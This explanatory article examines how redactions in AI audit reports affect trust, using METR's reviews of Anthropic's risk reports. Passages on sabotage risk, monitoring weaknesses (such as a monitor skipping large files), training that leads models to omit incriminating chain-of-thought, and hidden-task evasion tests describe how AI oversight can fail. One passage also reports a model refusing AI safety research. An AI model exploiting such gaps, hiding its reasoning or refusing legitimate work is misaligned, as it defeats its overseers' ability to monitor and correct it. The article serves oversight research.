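# Redaction of AI audit findings and how readers can trust redacted reports

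## What gets withheld from AI audit reports, and what a reader needs to be told

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it. The auditor gathers evidence, checks the organisation's claims against it and writes a report. Much of the evidence, such as training methods, security arrangements and the results of tests on weapons-related knowledge, is confidential, so published reports often have parts missing. Redaction means removing specific text from a document before publication and marking the gap. A reader cannot tell from the gap alone whether the missing text supports the report's conclusion, has no bearing on it or would overturn it.

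Freedom-of-information courts, chemical regulators and securities regulators dealt with redacted documents long before AI audits existed. Each has had to decide who may remove text, what readers learn about the removal, and who can check it.

### Auditors, auditees and regulators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of a leading AI company as a combination of verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. They argue that both need deep access to non-public information, partly because a company may run its most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders who test the public product can't examine them.

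The auditee is the company or public body being audited. A regulator is a public body with legal power over the auditee, and may be entitled to the full report when the public is not. The engaging party is whoever hires the auditor. The term is in the glossary of *Government Auditing Standards*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In AI, the engaging party is usually the auditee. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments are done under confidential contracts negotiated individually between developer and evaluator, and that developers have substantial influence over what the evaluator may examine, when, and what becomes public.

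Some auditors write their own reports. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. In other cases the company writes the report and an outsider reviews it. For example, METR published reviews of two sections of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on October 20 and November 5, 2026. Who writes the report affects who holds the full text and who redacts it.

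According to *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for a structured reporting format, governance frameworks rely on audits to identify risks, push developers towards more responsible practices and involve more people in deployment. Publication matters because people outside the company can take part only if they can read the auditor's findings and have reason to believe them.

### Redactions, unmarked omissions and summaries

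A black bar shows readers that something is missing. An unmarked omission leaves information out of a public report with no sign that it is gone, so readers do not know to ask about it. A summary replaces the full text with a shorter one. Readers know that it leaves out detail but not which detail, and the writer's choice of emphasis can mislead them even when every sentence is true.

AI developers often leave details out of their reports without marking the omission, which need not be deliberate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, because the reports that developers publish alongside new models frequently lack basic details of method. One example is OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change may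 well have improved the test, but readers can interpret the score only if the developer documents the change. The paper also cites the worse practice of giving results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it would after someone got around the safeguards, and a reader who does not know the test conditions cannot correct for that.

Brundage and colleagues would give different audiences full, redacted or summarised versions of an audit report. The company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. Other employees and other government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The public would rely heavily on that statement, because a summary doesn't show where material has been left out.

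### Grounds for withholding

A ground for withholding is the stated reason for a redaction. AI audits have three main grounds, and the examples below are invented.

Trade secrecy covers information that has commercial value because competitors lack it. Suppose an auditor checks a company's account of how it trained a model, and the audit report describes the order in which the company presented its training data to halve its costs. A rival could then copy the method for free. The company would bear the loss, and if it expects such losses, it will show the next auditor less.

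Suppose instead that the auditor finds that the software monitoring the company's AI agents skips any file above a certain size, and the repair will take two months. If the report included this finding, a thief or anyone else trying to misuse the system could use large files to avoid detection. This is the security ground for redaction, and the harm can reach the company's customers as well as the company.

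Hazardous capability details are different because the content itself is dangerous. An auditor testing whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen might quote the model's correct answer about a step where novices usually fail. Once the report was published, anyone could use that answer without access to the model, and publication couldn't be undone. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) advises evaluators not to publish questions from such tests, but to explain how they built and validated the question set, perhaps with synthetic examples that carry no risk.

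ISED adds that evaluators keep part of their test sets private because published questions end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the capability being tested. Withholding these questions protects future measurements and has nothing to do with the company's interests.

A redaction made for a good reason can still harm the reader's understanding. It is proper to keep the hole in the monitoring software quiet for two months, but a reader who knew of it might reject a conclusion that the company monitors its agents well. Whether someone has a legitimate reason to remove a passage is therefore a separate question from whether the passage is material, meaning that it would change a reader's view of the conclusions.

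### What a reader needs to know

A reader who cannot have the missing text can still have information about it. Six items cover most of what is useful.

- Where the gaps are, and roughly how long. A missing line in an appendix on office security matters less than a missing page in the argument for the main conclusion.
- The ground for each gap. A reader can then ask whether the ground is plausible at that spot; "public safety" over a paragraph about staffing would need explaining.
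- Whether the missing text is material, alone or together with the other gaps.
- Who decided on the removal. An auditee has an interest in hiding failures that an auditor or a regulator should not share.
- Who else read the full text, and whether they were free to object in public.
- Whether the visible text is unaltered. Someone with the power to delete a paragraph may also have the power to soften the sentence after it, and a softened sentence leaves no mark.

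Two documents can tell readers most of what they need to know about redactions. A redaction log lists each redaction's location, the kind of content removed and the reason for removing it. A redaction attestation is a statement by someone who has read the full text about what the redactor removed, why, and whether it matters. For hazardous material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of the attestation in which the developer leaves the sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. Neither document can be too specific, since a precise description of what is missing may help an adversary work it out.

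Some evaluators have adopted rules like these. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio does redact, it commits to saying whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR (2026) had the unredacted text of one Anthropic report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria that METR had set.

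Even a very short attestation can help readers if it lists what was withheld. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the public version lacked further details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. None of this, he wrote, had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have only METR's word for that, but they do know from the list that specific wording of the assurances was withheld, which they could not have learned from a bare statement that the redactions were unimportant. This is useful to a sceptic because the exact wording of an assurance can matter a good deal. Sato thought the arrangement reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as a formal instrument of oversight. That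 is a fair qualification, and it also limits how far the example can be generalised.

### The Yellow Book rule

Government auditors settled part of this question long ago. GAO's standards, known as the Yellow Book, guide auditors of public programmes in the United States and elsewhere. The 2007 edition already had a section on confidential and sensitive information, in its chapter *Reporting Standards for Financial Audits*. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025.

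GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* sets out the current rule. Auditors who leave confidential or sensitive information out of a report should disclose the omission and explain why it is necessary. They should then consider whether the omission could distort the results or "conceal improper or illegal practices", and revise the report where necessary so that readers do not draw the wrong conclusion. This second duty is more demanding, because an auditor who cannot publish the evidence of a weakness may still have to tone down a favourable sentence that the evidence contradicts.

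GAO's example of a sensitive detail is information about a particular programme's computer security that someone could misuse, and the same example would apply to an AI company. Auditors may put such information in a separate limited-use report and send it only to the people responsible for acting on the recommendations. If public-records law might force the release of that report, they may write down only general information and convey the details orally. This protects the sensitive details but leaves later reviewers with less of a record to check.

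GAO's *Report Content* also says that auditors should report significant constraints on their work, including refusals of access to records or people and excessive delays in granting it. An attestation about redactions can cover only material the auditor has seen, which excludes any file the auditee never handed over. Brundage and colleagues regard incomplete disclosure to auditors as one of the main obstacles to strong AI audits, because a small concealed change, such as a disabled safety feature, can have large consequences.

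The Yellow Book has two weaknesses as a model for AI audit reports. First, auditors may describe missing material in general terms, so readers learn that something was left out and why, but not necessarily where or how much. Second, auditors need not disclose an omission if the information is not necessary to meet the audit's objectives. This exception is sensible for trivial details, but it allows auditors to leave out whatever they judge irrelevant without telling readers, and narrower objectives allow more of these omissions. The Yellow Book also does not bind a private evaluator working under contract for an AI company.

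### Silence as bad news

There is an argument in economics that readers could manage without any such rule, because they would treat silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman published one version in 1981, and Milgrom (1981) published another in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Economists call the process that leads buyers to expect this "unravelling".

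Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the seller knows the figure and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this. If every seller below 50 stayed silent, buyers would value a silent seller's product at 25, the average for that group. Every silent seller above 25 would then do better by publishing. Once they did, the silent group's average would fall to 12.5, giving more sellers a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst seller had nothing to gain. By this reasoning, a company with a good audit would publish all of it, and a reader could assume that every redaction covers the worst thing that might be there.

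The argument fails when silence has innocent explanations. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching notes from Duke University, gives the two standard ones, which are that publishing may hurt the person who does it or that the silent person may have no information to give. The first applies to redaction. Suppose the seller in the example loses 20 points by publishing, because a competitor will learn something. A seller of quality *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent when *t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40. Everyone below 40 now stays silent, including sellers with middling products, so buyers should still mark silence down, but to 20 instead of 0.

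Real redactions are further from the textbook case because the harm from publishing a passage depends on the secret in it, and may have little to do with whether the passage is flattering. For example, a company has reason to redact a clever training method as a trade secret even if the method is entirely safe. Redactions can therefore cover both legitimate secrets and bad news, which lets a company hide unfavorable findings among its own legitimate redactions and those of other companies. Researchers have studied securities filings to find out how often firms use confidentiality to hide bad news.

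People may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, one player held private information and could disclose it to another or stay silent. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. The other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. A laboratory game is very different from an audit report, but readers of redacted reports tend to lack this feedback because they seldom get to see what was redacted.

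### A worked example

How far a reader should mark down a redaction, and how much an attestation should restore, is a matter of probability. All the numbers that follow are invented. Call a passage adverse if reading it would lower a reader's confidence in the report's conclusion, and harmless if it would not. One passage in five is adverse. The company redacts 90% of the adverse passages and 30% of the harmless ones, the latter for good reasons such as trade secrecy. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a redacted passage is adverse:

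(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

An attester now reads the full text and states whether each redaction is material. A strict attester calls 95% of the harmless redactions immaterial, but also 10% of the adverse ones, either by mistake or to be obliging. A lenient attester calls the same share of harmless redactions immaterial, but also 70% of the adverse ones. The figures per thousand passages are as follows.

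| Passages | Adverse | Harmless | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Left visible | 20 | 560 | 3% |
| Redacted | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Redacted, and the strict attester calls them immaterial | 18 | 228 | 7% |
| Redacted, and the lenient attester calls them immaterial | 126 | 228 | 36% |

A reader who judges only by the visible text would conclude that 3% of the report is adverse, when the true figure is 20%. A statement from the strict attester lowers the chance that a given redaction covers adverse material from 43% to 7%, but the same statement from the lenient attester lowers it only to 36%.

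How much a reader can infer from a redaction also depends on how often the company redacts harmless passages. If it never did, every bar would cover an adverse passage, which is the unravelling result. The chance that a bar covers an adverse passage would stay at 20% if the company redacted harmless and adverse passages at the same rate. Rules that reduce needless redaction therefore make the remaining redactions stronger evidence of adverse findings, and more embarrassing for the company.

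Most of the attestation's value comes from the attester's willingness to object. If the strict attester cleared all of the harmless redactions instead of 95%, the 7% would hardly change. An objection is also informative, since 162 of the 174 redactions (93%) that this attester declines to call immaterial are adverse. But an objection helps the reader only if the attester can publish it.

The chance of a hidden adverse passage also grows with the number of redactions. If the strict attester has called ten redactions immaterial and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one redaction hides an adverse passage is about 53%. One adverse passage would not necessarily overturn a conclusion, but this risk is a reason to ask the attester about the combined effect of all the redactions as well as about each one.

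Readers can't observe how often an attester fails to object when adverse text is redacted. They have only indirect evidence: whether the attester read everything, who paid the attester, what the contract allowed the attester to publish, and whether the attester has ever publicly objected to a redaction.

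## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of their redactions

Anthropic's risk reports provide more than a year of this indirect evidence about one attester. Anthropic writes and redacts each report, and METR reviews it with access to non-public material. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the two organisations repeatedly changed the terms of these reviews, including how much METR could read, whether it commented on the redactions, and how much control Anthropic had over METR's text.

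### The October 2025 pilot

Anthropic published the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on October 28, 2025. It assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, would act on its own and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for its model Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable, calls for a written case that it has reduced the risks from misalignment in models above a certain threshold. No model had reached that threshold, and the report describes itself as a trial of both the written case and the process for reviewing it.

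Anthropic (2025) said it redacted passages of the pilot report that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR could read all the redacted text, and so could Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees more broadly. Many people inside the company could therefore have noticed a dishonest redaction, but the public would have learned of it only if one of them spoke out.

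METR began its review on August 20, when Anthropic sent it a draft with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. Anthropic also asked for public comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria that came with the request.

- Scope is the general nature and extent of the redactions. METR described them as relatively small. They covered technical details of data filtering and model training, changes from one generation of models to the next, and how far Anthropic's internal research had progressed.
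- Justification is whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company has stated in public. METR agreed that the redacted text fell under the two grounds.
- Balance weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. A passage can be a real trade secret and still fail this test if the public has a strong enough need for it. METR thought that publishing the redacted text would have had marginal or negative value for transparency or safety in each case.
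- Materiality is whether any redaction bears on a substantive disagreement between METR and the report's claims.

The materiality test is worded more narrowly than a reader would want. Taken literally, it covers hidden text on points where METR disagrees with Anthropic, but not hidden text that METR's agreement depends on. In practice, METR applied the test to any redaction that mattered to its assessment of the claims, and it found some.

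Those redactions removed the evidence for two parts of Anthropic's case that risk was low. The first was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the second was that the newer Opus 4.1 was close enough to Opus 4 for the same report to cover it. Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to summarise what it had removed. According to the final version, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate and the details themselves, and called these the only material redactions in the report.

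The summary shows readers what kind of evidence was redacted and that METR relied on it. But readers depended on effective-compute estimates that they could not see and that METR disclosed it could not directly verify.

Anthropic marked every place where it had removed text. METR confirmed this in its review, to give the public some assurance that the redactions did not affect other parts of the report. Readers of the public version cannot check this themselves, but a reviewer with both versions can compare them line by line.

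### The assurance checklist

METR used more than the redacted report. Early in the review, it sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to rest on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its performance on tests of dangerous capabilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, including whether Anthropic had confirmed each assumption.

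METR tried to check the answers by other means. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and it sought interviews with employees who had not yet read them so that it could compare their accounts with the answers. By publication, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, and METR reported the number so that readers could judge it.

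METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitoring systems read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and a model that is penalised in training for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and adds that METR has further details.

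Anthropic's first answer was wrong because the company had not looked closely enough, which is a risk with any checklist. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the answer was dishonest. Readers learned of the error only because METR described the exchange in an appendix.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave the same two grounds for redaction as in the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redacted passages, each with a footnote stating the ground. These footnotes serve as a small redaction log and let METR comment on each reason separately.

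Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the label in general but found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property. "Commercially sensitive" would have been accurate for that passage. The distinction is useful because readers might take the first label to mean a technique that a rival could copy, while the second can cover almost any fact a company would prefer its rivals not to know. Anthropic redacted the fifth passage for "public safety reasons". METR would have written "public safety and operational security reasons", which shows that the passage also concerns the company's own defences.

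METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR did not identify the passage, so outsiders could not easily press Anthropic to release that information.

Private correspondence with Anthropic affected METR's review more than the redactions did. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers led METR to withdraw two objections and downgrade a third from significant to minor. For example, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained privately, and METR marked the objection "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers learn that METR found the explanation convincing,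 but not what the explanation was.

In their correspondence, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in an experiment that tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than the risk report stated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR published both reactions in its review, giving readers a correction that was missing from the risk report.

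METR's four criteria covered only text that Anthropic had written into the risk report and then removed, not information it had left out from the start, however important. METR therefore did not assess whether Anthropic should have included any of this correspondence.

Changes to the report during the review created a further difficulty. Anthropic sent METR one version on February 11 and a revised one on March 3, and METR reviewed each separately. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues because of the revisions. When the reviews came out on March 12, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the March 3 version, though not necessarily its exact wording. METR also said it would publish a further review if any changes materially affected its opinions. Until the update appeared, the public could not read the version covered by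 METR's second review.

### Unpublished evidence in the February 2026 report

Anthropic also published a broader Risk Report, dated February 2026, which covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic redacted one entire appendix, including its title, which the table of contents replaces with "Appendix redacted". The neighbouring appendices cover security standards and the protection of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A reader might guess that the missing appendix is also about security, but has no indication of how long it was.

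In May 2026 METR published a review of another section of the report, on automated research and development. That section covered the risk that AI systems could take over research, in AI or in fields such as weapons technology, and advance it faster than people could safely manage. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not ask for comment on any redactions in the section. But the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, internal monitoring of the pace of research and a survey of 16 employees. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

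The survey, which was the main evidence, asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first given other answers. Anthropic had asked those five to clarify and had disclosed their initial answers in a separate document. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the report had counted a missing answer as a "no".

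METR had also obtained the survey questions. The least alarming answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee could choose whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs to a decision about the model's risk level, and one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could push employees towards low estimates.

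On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating research in any dangerous field. METR wrote a second version of the review that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result, but recommended that readers use the original.

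Applying the four criteria would not have revealed the error in this section, because no one had asked METR to review any redactions there. The error was in a single summary sentence, and only someone with access to the underlying answers could have found it. An attestation that covers only redactions does not rule out such errors.

### The August 2026 report and Claude's objection

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared on August 14, 2026, and covered the period up to July 15. It has separate sections on the scope of its redactions and on changes to the review process. It also includes Claude's review of the misalignment section, which assesses the Claude model family.

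The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained this review. Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to the company's internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. This was broader than METR's four criteria because it covered omissions as well as redactions. The model took 24 minutes. Its review first disclosed a conflict of interest, then described the section as candid and largely faithful.

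The review contained three criticisms. First, one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, letting some test material into the training data. Third, Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude wrote that the company could have published an account without the sensitive specifics, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

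Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The Next Web reports no similar concession about the incident, which Anthropic left out of the public version.

Claude is not an independent reviewer in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions, decided what it could open and chose to publish the result. Readers also cannot tell how thoroughly it searched the company's records in 24 minutes, or whether another run would have produced the same criticisms. Still, the objection deserves some weight because it went against the interest of Anthropic, which commissioned the review. Readers also learned from it that there was an incident, that Anthropic had removed all of it, and that a reviewer with the full record considered it important. Anthropic could test the objection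 most easily by asking an outside reviewer whether a shortened account was feasible.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also limited specific weaknesses in its monitoring to the unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. A future model trained on the public report could otherwise learn where the monitoring is weak. This is a redaction on security grounds, with the system under assessment as the possible adversary.

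The report also disclosed a failure that no review of redactions would have caught. For eleven months, safeguards against biological misuse had not covered traffic from contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. The February report did not mention the gap because Anthropic had not found it yet. Anthropic has since revised its February rating for this category of risk from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist.

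In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considered the August report moderately good news, assuming Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it. Readers had little basis for that assumption when the report came out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that elects part of the company's board, had gained the power to request an outside review but had not used it. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time.

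### METR's two reviews of the August report

METR published its first review on October 20, more than nine weeks after the report. In the pilot, Anthropic had published the report and METR's review on the same day. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators and did not benefit from it.

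The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They also reported that examples missing from the public version had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is more useful than a statement that the redactions were or were not material. Readers learn that they should trust the monitoring less than the published text would lead them to, without any weakness being revealed. It also separates the effect on one argument from the effect on the overall conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues could accept the low rating because they thought the models were incapable of causing a catastrophe, however good or bad the monitoring was. For a more capable model, the conclusion would depend more on monitoring,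 and the same missing examples could then change it.

METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on November 5. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which could describe a gain of 30% or 90%. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

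### Anthropic's control over METR's text

Anthropic could also remove text from METR's reviews, and METR disclosed the terms each time.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Effect that METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted report, checklist answers, one staff interview | Publication review under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes by Anthropic |
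| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, written answers | Redaction and a general veto | One minor issue reworded to reveal less |
| Automated R&D, May 2026 | Report, unpublished supplement, written answers | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and a veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Automated R&D, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Important redactions described in the review |

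A veto is more worrying than a power to redact, because a company could use it to suppress an unfavourable review entirely. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that a review was under way. If Anthropic had then vetoed publication, outsiders would have known that METR had started a review and never published it. This makes a secret veto difficult, but a reviewer could still soften its criticism to avoid a veto. METR reported that the publication process did not change its conclusions in the pilot or in October 2026, but readers have only METR's word for this.

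In March and May 2026, METR described Anthropic's veto as part of a process still being tested and hoped to limit Anthropic to redactions in future. In its terms for the November review, METR mentions only redaction. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. Without this right, a reviewer's own report could contain an unmarked omission.

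### Whether METR is independent enough

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

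The argument about authority is the hardest to answer, and METR's own disclosures support it. A bank supervisor has the legal power to demand documents, while METR reads what Anthropic agrees to show it, under a contract that has included a veto. The evidence on staffing is less clear. An overstretched staff could explain the single interview and the "relatively lightweight" review, but so could short deadlines or limited access.

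Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Disclosing a conflict gives readers reason to be careful, but it does not remove the reviewer's reason to be lenient.

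Readers cannot tell from METR's verdicts on redactions whether it is lenient. In the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report, METR accepted every redaction except part of one passage, which it thought could be public. Under the worked example's invented figures, if 43% of a company's redactions are adverse, the lenient attester would call five out of five redactions immaterial about 40% of the time, and the strict attester only about 7% of the time. If all five redactions are harmless, either attester would clear them 77% of the time. A clean result may therefore mean that the company redacted honestly or that the attester was lenient.

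METR's other findings are better evidence. While Anthropic held a veto, METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate and that a survey summary was wrong. It later published the finding that the full record made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. A very lenient reviewer would probably have published none of this. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a case in which METR rejects the rating because of evidence that Anthropic wants to withhold.

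Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing more of the evidence makes a reviewer's independence less important. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but she does not want them to have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. If a report gives the evidence and methods, readers can form their own view and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

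Cotra concedes that redactions to protect intellectual property make perfect transparency impossible. The doubts about METR's independence therefore matter most where Anthropic has withheld the most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an extreme case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

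## METR's 2026 report on Anthropic's research speed and the dispute over its unredacted text

On November 5, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's section on automated research and a report of its own on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. This time the auditor wrote the text of the report and the auditee redacted it. If a company's models help build their successors, new generations may arrive faster, leaving outsiders less time to assess each one. Competitors would also want the measurements that could show this.

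### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, compared with one for the pilot review a year earlier. It also studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says METR also drew on employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

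Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR received more access than it had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore worked from records and interviews that Anthropic had agreed to provide.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result. Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. The main figures are based on different evidence.

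| Figure | What it describes | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | Main analysis of benchmark scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | Alternative choices in the analysis |
| 1.4 times | Acceleration with all developers' models included | Wider comparison of benchmark scores |
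| About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Improvement on well-specified tasks | Judgement on all the evidence, including redacted evidence |
| About 80% | Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Subjective estimate, with substantial uncertainty |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range from 1.3 to 3 is looser still. It is the spread of answers that would not have surprised METR after seeing everything, and readers cannot recalculate it from the published data. Commentators have misread this range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels it a confidence interval, and *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the factor by which the pace could still increase.

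METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method rather than computing power) that might help readers choose between these explanations.

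Some of the evidence that remained public is weak. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and on average they said it made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, and that a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run. One researcher said AI had let people try ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

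### What Anthropic removed

According to Faisal, Anthropic received the unredacted report on October 22, two weeks before publication. The terms matched those of METR's review of the same day. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic did not have to show that publication would cause harm, or that the harm would outweigh the public's interest in the text.

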